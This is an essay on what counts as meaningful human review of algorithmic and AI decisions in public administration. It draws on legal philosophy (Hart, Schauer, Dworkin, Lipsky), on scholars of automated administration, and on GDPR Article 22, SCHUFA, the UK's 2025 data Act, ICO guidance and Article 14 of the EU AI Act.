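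For other uses, the agency has to consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He calls an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous, open testing shows that it is accurate and fair enough for the task, given the stakes. The table sets out his recommendations.

| | Decision needs little individual judgment | Decision needs much individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
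| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide most or all cases, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Green uses "discretion" to mean individual judgment, including the judgment needed to apply a vague standard to the facts. In that sense, applying an earnings limit requires very little discretion, while applying a test of vulnerability requires a lot. He would therefore leave the decision on Mr A mainly to people even if the council had an excellent tool. He objects to governments treating human oversight as a cure for bad systems, but he also says they should not simply remove it.

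An agency that wants officials and an algorithm to work together has to show that they can. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick to run, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the results after launch. Until it has such evidence, everyone should assume that the proposed oversight does not work.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The departments must first publish reports on the technology, and the council discusses them at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests extending the US notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments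 and explains how the final rule takes them into account. Notice and comment is a weaker check than a council vote, because the agency that wants the system also makes the final choice.

Either procedure would give the public a say that it doesn't get from a reviewer's signature, but a particular applicant still wouldn't learn from it why the council refused to house him.

### The case for automated administration

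Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the failings of officials. People get tired, forget things, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe and treat members of different racial groups differently. In the US, disability benefit decisions differ markedly between officials. Coglianese and Lai argue that a system is worth using if it does a specific task better than the current staff, even if it isn't perfect.

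They cite a study that found that using algorithms in bail decisions could reduce jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another found that environmental regulators could identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules by using machine learning to choose which sites to inspect.

Both figures are estimates of what would happen if officials adopted the algorithms. They also concern predictions that someone can later check, such as whether a site was breaking the rules. They are good evidence for using algorithms to direct inspections, but much weaker evidence about evaluative criteria, where no later event settles the answer. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the general argument that machines would decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations,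 which arguments for automation do not fully take into account.

Coglianese and Lai also argue that US law contains no intrinsic bar to automated administration, even when no person reviews the result. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what the constitutional right to due process requires by weighing the private interests at stake, the risk of error, and the cost to the government. A system that makes fewer errors at a lower cost would do well on this test, even without a human decision-maker. They cite *Loomis*, the case that Green criticises, as a sign that courts will accept algorithms that advise a human decision-maker.

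Officials must usually give reasons, and a machine-learning system may not supply any that people can follow. Coglianese and Lai expect courts to accept a general explanation of how an agency designed the algorithm and what data it uses. This may well be enough for a court reviewing the system, but it would be of little use to a claimant who wants to know which document would have changed the result.

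They set four preconditions for automation. The agency needs adequate resources, a precisely stated goal, enough data, and data that fit the people whose cases the system will decide. A vague goal such as "reasonableness" does not meet the second condition until someone expresses it mathematically. One-off questions fail the third. In their example, it would be hard to assemble a dataset showing whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular junction on 23 July.

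An earnings limit can meet all four conditions. The test of whether someone would be "significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person" could meet them only if the designers replaced it with something measurable, such as predicted hospital admissions. That measure would be a new criterion, which neither Parliament nor the courts had set. The conditions therefore exclude many of the decisions where the case for mapping is strongest.

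### A right to a good machine decision

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks what could justify a legal right to have a person decide. (He is not the Huq who devised the homelessness example.) He points out that no decision is purely the machine's, because people choose the type of model, select and label the training data, and adjust the system when results are poor. A right to a human decision therefore has to be a claim about timing, namely that a person must step in after the system has classified someone.

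Aziz Huq then considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

On accuracy, he argues that US courts treat due process as a requirement on the whole system. The system must keep errors across all cases to an acceptable level, but no individual has a right to a correct result. If a machine makes fewer errors overall, accuracy is a reason to use it. On dignity, he questions the assumption that people always feel more respected by a human decision-maker. A welfare claimant may face a hurried official who dislikes them, and might prefer a process in which no stranger judges them. He offers this as a possibility, without evidence that most claimants feel that way.

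Aziz Huq also considers automation bias. He thinks frequent audits may protect people better than a right that each person must invoke, because individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard".

He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open exactly what privacy, equality and due process would add. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. By contrast, many governments have endorsed some form of human review with final authority, at least in their published principles. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them.

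Aziz Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve ethical judgment, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. He also thinks many legal questions have an ethical component. His limits rest partly on what machine learning could do in 2020, and that part is out of date. Language models can now apply a vague standard to a file and write out reasons, as Nevada's drafting tool does for unemployment appeals. This progress does not resolve whether an agency should let a model settle an ethical question.

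### Deference to audit

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a rule for courts based on auditing. When someone challenges a US agency's decision, the court usually reviews the agency's record to decide whether its reasons were adequate. Caputo thinks this works badly for AI because an agency can offer a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with what produced the output. The court would then learn only that the agency "can tell a good story".

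Under his alternative, "deference to audit", the court would ask whether the agency had properly tested its system. It would work roughly as follows.

1. The agency compiles a "Model and System Dossier". This describes what the system does, who reviews its outputs, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how it can fail and how it has changed.
2. Auditors check the system and the dossier. They could come from the agency itself and from outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.
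3. If someone challenges a decision, the court checks whether the agency met the audit standards. If it did, the court presumes that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable.
4. The challenger can still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed. It is not enough to argue that AI is untrustworthy in general.

The agency would also have to reopen the matter when it made a major change to the system. If retraining changed the approval rate for disability claims or the factors the system relied on, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects.

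The main attraction of auditing the system is its low cost, since one evaluation can support thousands of decisions. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Nobody knows yet whether it will, and deferring to audits is still only a proposal.

A good audit must also measure the right thing. As with the homelessness tool, agreement with officers' past decisions would not be enough, so somebody would have to map a set of cases for the auditor to compare with the system's results. For evaluative criteria, auditing can reduce the number of cases that people must map, but not to zero.

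### The person whose case is unusual

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that approving a system in general does not justify its decision to someone whose case is unusual. A tool could pass every audit and still be wrong about Mr A, because the application form has no place to record that his sister is about to move out.

Aziz Huq himself retells a real example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Good average accuracy would not have helped her. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue that people need an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as rules for whole systems.

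Defenders of system-level control can answer that appeals and sampling will catch such cases. Appeals have an advantage because the applicant often knows the unusual fact. Mr A knows that his sister is leaving, but an officer who maps his file might overlook her statement. Sampling, in which officials re-examine a random selection of decisions, can find errors that affect people who never complain. Both are cheaper than having an officer map every case.

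Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a council makes 10,000 decisions and re-examines 200 at random. If the tool has mishandled 100 cases in the same way, there is about an 87% chance that the sample will include at least one. If it has mishandled only five, the chance is about 10%. Even when there are 100, the sample will include only two on average. The council can help the other 98 people only if it recognises the pattern and looks for their cases.

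Green criticises laws that offer human review on request because they rely on the person the decision went against to appeal. Many people don't know they have this right or lack the means to use it, and a correction may come too late to prevent harm. This is a difficulty for anyone who shares his scepticism about case-by-case review but wants to rely on appeals.

An applicant also has to know what to dispute, and he can't learn that from a rubber-stamped refusal. If the council writes that Mr A can manage because his sister gives him his tablets, he will see the mistake immediately. Appeals therefore work better when someone has matched the facts of the case to the criteria before the original decision.

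How far appeals and sampling can replace review before the decision depends largely on how much harm a temporary mistake does. An agency that wrongly withholds a small refund can pay it later with interest, but a council that wrongly turns away a man with epilepsy can't undo the seizures he has on the street while he waits for his appeal.

### How mapping fits with system-level control

Most of these proposals are compatible with requiring mapping. Green's demand for evidence applies to mapping as to any other form of oversight. If experiments showed that officers who map outputs catch no more errors than those who don't, an agency that followed his approach would have to redesign or drop the requirement.

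Caputo comes close to recommending mapping for some decisions. He suggests that agencies audit reviewers at random to find those who approve outputs faster than they could check them. For the highest-stakes decisions, he would let agencies require officials to write down their own reasons. If those reasons had to address the legal test and the evidence, they would closely resemble a mapped note.

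The scapegoating argument adds a condition, because a mapped note puts an officer's name under a written finding and makes it easier to blame her if the finding is wrong. Blaming her is fair if she had the evidence, enough time and the power to depart from the output. If her manager gave her four minutes and a one-page summary, the note would mainly help the manager avoid blame. A council that requires mapping should therefore record how long the officer had and which documents she could open.

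Mapping is incompatible with the claim that approving a system is enough to make every later result a human decision. Few scholars who favour system-level control make that claim for evaluative criteria. Green would leave decisions based on such criteria mainly to people, and Aziz Huq would not give machines decisions that involve ethical judgment.

The practical disagreement is mostly about determinate criteria. If an agency has reliable wage records, Green would let a trustworthy system apply an earnings limit with little or no human involvement, and Coglianese and Lai would accept full automation if it outperformed the staff. Requiring an officer to map every such case would conflict with both positions and achieve little. An agency could limit mapping to evaluative criteria and unusual cases, but it would then need a way to recognise the unusual cases, such as that of a claimant whose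 employer paid last year's wages in January.

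## The view that good judgment goes beyond stated criteria

A reviewer can map a case to the stated criteria correctly and still reach a bad result. Accurate wage records put the claimant whose employer paid last year's wages in January over the earnings limit, so mapping leads to a refusal. But if she used the money to repay what she had borrowed while she was unpaid, she may be as poor as people under the limit.

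On the third view of human agency, cases like hers are the reason to involve a person at all. An official who only checks whether each listed condition is met may exercise no more judgment than a program that does the same. Requiring officials to follow explicit criteria could therefore reduce their agency. Most of the arguments for this view come from legal philosophy and ethics and predate the use of AI in government.

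### Where the words of a rule run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that any general rule is clear in some cases and uncertain in others. He called this open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Rules of interpretation can't remove all doubt, because they use general words too.

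Hart thought better drafting would not solve the problem, because lawmakers are "men, not gods". They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they missed. Whoever banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than cars, but not whether it mattered more than a child's toy. The person who applies the rule to the toy has to decide that. If an AI system classifies the toy as a vehicle, its output already contains the decision, and a reviewer who ticks "vehicle" may not notice that there was one to make.

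Hart still saw a use for fixed rules. He pointed out that everyone needs to know which side of the road to drive on, even though it hardly matters which side is chosen. Other matters vary too much for a fixed rule, so the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care" and leaves the details to be decided later.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule can also give a bad result even when it is clear. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains this by treating a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. A restaurant's ban on dogs covers too much if it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and too little if it lets in a bear.

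Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there. A passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the passenger is asleep, so he has clearly broken the rule.

Schauer finds the same clear conflict in *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. The state's law on wills let anyone named in a will inherit, with exceptions only for fraud, duress and incapacity. Elmer Palmer, who was named in his grandfather's will, killed him. Both the majority and the dissenting judge accepted that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him inherit.

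Schauer's earlier article describes three ways to handle such conflicts. A rule-based decision-maker treats the rule as a reason to act even when it fits the case badly. A particularist treats it as a rule of thumb and drops it when it gives the wrong answer. A "rule-sensitive" particularist also looks for the best result in each case, but weighs the value of having a rule in deciding what that is. Schauer regards these as points on a continuum, and real officials may fall anywhere along it.

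### A penalty that meets every criterion

In an invented case, an employment office pays a benefit to people who are looking for work. Under its published policy, the office stops a claimant's benefit for four weeks if the claimant misses two appointments within three months without telling the office beforehand. The policy has no exceptions. Its purpose, according to its introduction, is to keep claimants engaged in the search for work.

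Ms B missed appointments on 4 March and 2 April and told nobody in advance. On both mornings she was working a trial shift at a warehouse, which had called her in at short notice and made her leave her phone in a locker. A letter from the warehouse is in her file. An AI system checks the attendance record and the message log, finds that she meets both criteria for the penalty, and recommends it.

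A reviewer bound by the criteria opens the same record and log, confirms both findings and stops the benefit. She has tested the output against the criteria, so she isn't rubber-stamping it. But it is hard to identify any judgment she has added to the system's two checks, and she may even think the result is wrong.

A discretionary reviewer also reads the warehouse's letter and considers the rule's purpose. Ms B missed two appointments about finding work because she was trying to get a job. He overrides the output because the penalty would punish the behaviour that the policy is meant to encourage.

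His reasoning could be narrower or broader than this. Schauer distinguishes the justification behind a single rule from everything a decision-maker might care about. A reviewer who looks only to the rule's purpose will consider the trial shifts. One who decides "all things considered" might also weigh Ms B's rent arrears, or her rudeness to a colleague last year. A rule-sensitive reviewer would also ask whether other claimants would still contact the office in advance if it excused those who didn't.

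Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, argues in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that sweeping policies need human decision-makers as "safety-valves" to produce fair results in some individual cases. He adds that someone may always turn up with relevant circumstances that an algorithm's training did not cover. This describes Ms B's position well if the system reads only the attendance record and the log. But a current language model that had the warehouse's letter could point out the trial shifts too. The case for a human reviewer therefore has to depend on who should have the authority to depart from a published rule, rather than on only a person being able to notice the shifts.

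### How much discretion the reviewer has

In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion". A sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgment to apply the standard. An umpire has it in another weak sense, because nobody can reverse the call. A sergeant who may pick any five men has discretion in the strong sense, because his orders don't set a standard for the choice. Dworkin added that people could still criticise the second sergeant for choosing stupidly or unfairly.

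An officer deciding whether a homeless applicant is "vulnerable" is like the sergeant choosing experienced men. A power to waive repayment of a benefit is closer to strong discretion. The reviewer in Ms B's case has neither kind, because the policy's wording is clear and it has no exceptions. If nobody checks his work, he has only the umpire's discretion, so his decision will stand even if he had no right to make it.

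Dworkin's account of *Riggs* offers the reviewer another argument. The court relied on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing, and Dworkin considered this principle part of the law that bound the judges. A reviewer could similarly say that the law already required him to read the policy in light of its purpose. This argument is harder for him to make than for a court, because a court has the authority to say what the law requires.

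Officials often have more discretion in practice than their instructions suggest. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argues that the individual decisions of front-line workers such as police officers, teachers and welfare staff effectively become public policy. Some of their work is too complicated for detailed instructions, and some calls for observation and judgment that are "not reducible to programmed formats", because the public wants compassion and flexibility from officials as well as impartiality.

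Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce this discretion. Lipsky describes welfare regulations that were so long and changed so often that staff could consistently enforce only the most basic ones. Software that checked every regulation in every case would remove much of the staff's discretion, perhaps without any legislature intending it.

Lipsky also gives a reason to doubt that freeing officials from criteria would produce many discretionary reviewers like Ms B's. Large caseloads push staff into shortcuts, and at worst into stereotyping and favouritism, so overworked officials without stated criteria may make up their own.

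### Particularism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, holds a more radical version of the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), his main argument starts from "holism" about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason in one case and no reason, or even an opposite reason, in another. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but not if the remark is also cruel. Similarly, a missed appointment might normally count against a claimant, but not if she missed it for a job trial.

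If holism is true, a list that gives each consideration a fixed weight will give the wrong answer in some cases. Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism compare good judgment to perception. John McDowell wrote that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person".

However, holism is compatible with rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists reply that a principle can specify when a consideration counts and when it does not. An example of such a rule is "A missed appointment counts against a claimant unless she was at a job trial."

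Particularism is also easier to accept in private life than in government. Critics say people need shared principles to predict what others will do. According to a review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dancy replies that people can generally rely on one another to do the right thing without principles, much as they rely on one another to act sensibly. This may be true of friends, but Ms B is dealing with a stranger who can stop her income, and she has no way to tell whether that stranger judges well.

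### Unstated considerations and arbitrary power

The example of Ms B makes the discretionary reviewer look good, because he used his freedom to consider something that plainly mattered. In 1968, under pressure from the federal government, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff had to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. Lipsky describes how staff undermined the rule to protect their traditional clients, who were elderly, poor and white. They stretched its provisions for exceptions and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing.

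Those officials used a lot of personal judgment, some of it sincere, since many objected to sending people to projects where those people did not want to live. They also defeated a policy against segregation. Sales argues more generally that officials may decide on a whim, even subconsciously, and that automated systems can apply rules more consistently if their designers avoid building in bias.

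Schauer treats rules as a way to allocate power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour can measure a driver's speed, but can't choose the limit or excuse speeding drivers. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" has much more power over motorists. The speed limit reduces the officer's agency, but it leaves the choice of limit with lawmakers and lets drivers know how to avoid a ticket. The criteria for Ms B's penalty limit the reviewer in the same way. Criteria can be biased, but people can at least read them and campaign to change them.

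### Exceptions and interpretation

An office can reduce the conflict by adding a residual ground, a criterion for exceptional cases that the others don't cover. Ms B's office could penalise only claimants who missed the appointments "for no good reason", the wording Britain's Welfare Reform Act 2012 uses in its rules on benefit sanctions. The criteria-bound reviewer would then have to consider the warehouse's letter, and she could reject the output by mapping it.

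The philosopher Richard Holton suggests reading the moral principle "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. A reviewer applying a residual ground likewise considers whether the listed facts are all that matter.

An exception has to be worded narrowly enough to exclude some considerations. If the policy said "unless a penalty would be inappropriate", almost any consideration could count, and a promise to apply stated criteria would mean little. The Boston staff also exploited provisions for exceptions that Lipsky considers reasonable. An office could require every exception to serve the rule's stated purpose and check who receives exceptions, though that check would not have caught the missing files.

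Another reply is that a reviewer can interpret a criterion while applying it. This answers the problem of open texture well. A reviewer who decides whether a toy car is a vehicle, or whether someone is "of good character", has to work out what the criterion means in that case, which a box-ticker doesn't do.

Interpretation helps Ms B less, because she did miss the appointments. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without considering its purpose. Schauer replies that words must carry some meaning apart from each particular use, or people could not understand sentences they had never heard before. A reviewer who recorded that Ms B "attended" because she was looking for work would be changing the rule while claiming to apply it. If the policy has no residual ground and the law gives the reviewer no power to depart from it, he should apply the penalty and tell the people who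 wrote the policy that it is punishing job seekers for job trials.

### Exhaustive criteria and stated reasons

The objection often treats two demands as one. One is that the criteria be exhaustive, so officials may rely on nothing else. The other is that officials state every reason they rely on, listed or not. An office could meet either demand without the other. For example, Ms B's office has an exhaustive list, but a letter that said only "penalty applied" would not show how the reviewer had used it.

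English courts have required officials to give reasons without holding them to an exhaustive list of criteria. In *Doody*, a case that Sales discusses, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary setting the minimum term for a life prisoner had to show "how his mind is working", even though he had wide discretion over the term. In *Venables*, the same court ruled that a Home Secretary had been wrong to consider newspaper campaigns when he set the term for two children who had committed murder. A court can correct such an error only if it knows what the official relied on.

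Hart and Schauer give good arguments against exhaustive criteria for many decisions, though not for all. A fixed deadline may be worth keeping even if it is occasionally harsh, because people can plan around it. It is much less clear that their arguments justify dropping the requirement that reviewers state their reasons. The discretionary reviewer who spared Ms B, for example, had a reason he could write in one sentence.

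Particularists might reply that nobody can list everything on which a reason depends. Dancy's own distinction between a reason and its "enablers", the background conditions that allow it to count, largely answers this objection. The trial shifts are the reason to spare Ms B, and one enabler is that the warehouse was really hiring. The reviewer need not list every enabler, but should record any that someone might reasonably dispute. Some philosophers reject the distinction and treat the whole set of conditions as the reason. On their view, the reviewer may be unable to state the reason completely but can still state it usefully.

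A more practical worry is that officials will write down acceptable reasons in place of their real ones. Lipsky describes US veterans' hospitals that could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later. Doctors apparently put patients on the pre-admission list because the patients needed treatment, although few were ever admitted. When the hospitals introduced a category for outpatients, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. The doctors had been recording a false reason because the rules did not allow their real one. This is evidence against closed lists of criteria, and it suggests that officials state their reasons more honestly when the list is open.

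The hardest case for requiring stated reasons is a reviewer who senses that something is wrong but can't say what. Particularists and generalists mostly agree that an act is right or wrong because of some other feature it has, so if her hunch is correct, there is something for her to find. She could treat the hunch as she would a risk score, as a prompt to look for evidence. If she finds none, a rule that every reason must be stated will sometimes require her to approve an output she correctly distrusts, and some of the resulting harm will fall on applicants. But if she were allowed to act on the hunch, an applicant could lose a benefit for a reason that neither of them could examine.

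## What law counts as a human decision

If an official refuses a benefit on a hunch, data protection law would probably treat the refusal as a human decision. That law mainly determines whether the affected person gets extra rights against a machine's decision. A court could still strike down the refusal as unlawful under administrative law, which governs whether a public body used its power properly.

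Legal tests also differ in what they require of the reviewer. Some require only that a person be present or have the power to override the output, while others also require that the person have adequate information. The strictest require reasons that connect the evidence to the legal criteria, which comes close to requiring mapping.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether a claimant will commit fraud. A public body may still take such decisions if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Article 22 remains in force, and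 *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it with an €825 million fine on Uber.

The protection depends on the word "solely". Read literally, the word excludes any decision with human involvement, and some official wording supports this reading. In *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a guide to the UK's former version of the article, the ICO wrote that a solely automated decision must have "no human involvement". LOTI points to a similar phrase in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding. Neither body accepts the literal reading, under which a clerk could avoid the law by pressing "confirm".

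European regulators rejected the literal reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight had to be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer also had to consider all the relevant data. In a 2019 summary, the ICO added that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not "routinely" apply it.

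These guidelines require the reviewer to have power and information as well as to be present. They don't specify what the reviewer should weigh the recommendation against, so a caseworker who compares it with her own idea of who deserves help has still weighed it.

### When the score is the decision

Often one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 on a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. A loan applicant refused by a bank had asked the agency how it calculated the score. The agency gave only a general outline and argued that the banks made the decisions.

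The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it, and the agency maintained that it had made no decision that required an explanation.

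The same could happen in government if a tax authority scored people for fraud and a benefits office stopped payments to those with high scores. Under *SCHUFA*, the tax authority's scoring might count as an automated decision even if an official in the benefits office signed each letter.

The ruling concerns how strongly the second organisation relies on the score. A very high rate of agreement suggests strong reliance but doesn't prove it. The court did not describe what a bank employee would have to do for the decision to become the bank's own.

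### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

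The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The old article generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the new ones generally allow them, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 22C requires it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

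In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes "human intervention", a review that a person can request after an automated decision, from "human involvement", which happens while the organisation is making the decision. If the involvement is meaningful, none of the Article 22C safeguards apply. An agency therefore has an incentive to overstate its reviewers' involvement, and a claimant whose file got only a token review may lose these safeguards as a result.

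An organisation's label for its system is poor evidence of what its reviewers do. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. But when it looked at recruitment tools for *Meaningful human involvement*, it found that most employers believed they were using decision support, while the evidence indicated that their decisions were solely automated.

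In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the same manager properly reviewed the green applications. Similarly, if a benefits office examined approvals carefully but refusals only briefly, the people it refused would not have had a human decision.

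### What the regulator expects of reviewers

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists what a human reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
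- consider the relevant data and the "factors on which the decision was based".

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. The ICO does not accept spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also holds that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because designers finish their work long before any case arrives. Under data protection law, then, a council could not claim to have decided every case by choosing and testing the tool.

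In the ICO's example of a simple rule, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and a program that then accepts or rejects each card is applying a decision a person has already made. Similarly, a program that only compares a claimant's recorded wages with an earnings limit might make no decision of its own, so Articles 22A to 22D would not apply. That would suit people who see little point in having officers repeat simple arithmetic. But if the program also had to judge which payments counted as earnings, it would be evaluating the claimant's data, and it would be much harder to argue that the Articles did not apply.

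None of the five criteria mentions the legal test for the decision. The last comes closest, but "factors on which the decision was based" could mean the features the model used. A reviewer who checked that a fraud score relied on accurate addresses and dates would have taken those factors into account, even if they had nothing to do with eligibility.

The ICO's guidance may change. The ICO has closed its consultation and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. On 13 November, its online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The final text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

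In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, as quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The committee wants reviewers to have more independence, and enough information, to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. These are recommendations rather than law. Requiring independence would catch some officers with automation bias whom the ICO's list might miss, although independence would be hard to prove.

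Parliament set a much lower standard for the intelligence services elsewhere in the same section of the 2025 Act. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision is therefore not entirely automated if an officer has that opportunity, even if the officer never looks at a file.

### Article 14 and the power to correct

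The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to assess benefit claims or asylum applications. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

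Under the 2024 Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses in government from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and asylum. When a particular agency must comply therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal. The Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

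Kevin Baum and Johann Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act require people to do different jobs, which they compare to a gate and a switch. An officer is a gate if the system can't issue a refusal until she approves it, because her contribution helps produce the decision. She is a switch if the system will issue the refusal unless she stops it, because the decision happens without her but she can correct it.

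On their account, the wording of Article 22 requires a person to approve each decision, while Article 14 requires an overseer with the preparation and position to notice problems, step in and substantially reduce the risks. They conclude that a well-run system of correction may protect people better than an approval step in which an officer signs everything.

The comparison is between good oversight and bad review. An officer who approves refusals without reading them would also fail the "token gesture" guidelines, so the two articles differ less in practice than in wording. Baum and Laux are more persuasive about what the law leads agencies to focus on. Because Article 22 is worded as a ban on decisions without people, an agency can concentrate on adding a person, whereas under Article 14 it must consider whether that person could catch a mistake.

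For an individual applicant, though, Article 14 has a serious limitation, because an overseer, as Baum and Laux define the role, need not take part in every decision. Someone who watches a dashboard and halts the system when refusals suddenly double may be an excellent overseer without reading any applicant's file. Audits of past decisions can also count as correction in their scheme, but they affect only future cases. Under the ICO's draft, neither watching the dashboard nor conducting the audit would count as human involvement in a decision that the overseer never looked at.

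Nothing prevents one officer from holding both roles, and in a small office there may be no alternative. Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict, because the officer oversees a process she helps to run. They suggest adding independent staff who look for patterns across cases, or software that shows officers where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

### Handing over a decision

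English administrative law is largely common law, which judges develop through their rulings. It applies to a public body's decisions whether or not they involve personal data. Among other things, it requires a body to exercise its own powers unless the law allows it to delegate them. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law*, a court that thought a computer had taken the decision might find that the body had unlawfully delegated its power.

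Parliament can permit a computer to make official decisions. The Social Security Act 1998, for instance, allows this for certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Lawmakers chose to require control of the system rather than review of each case. Without legislation like this, a public body can't assume that an officer's signature is enough.

A 1970 case shows that signing a decision is not always enough to make it the signer's own. A company, Lavender, wanted to extract gravel from farmland and appealed to the housing minister after the local authority refused permission. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such work if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. The court set the decision aside because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. He had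 the legal power to disagree, but his policy ensured that he wouldn't use it. An officer who has decided always to follow a tool is in much the same position.

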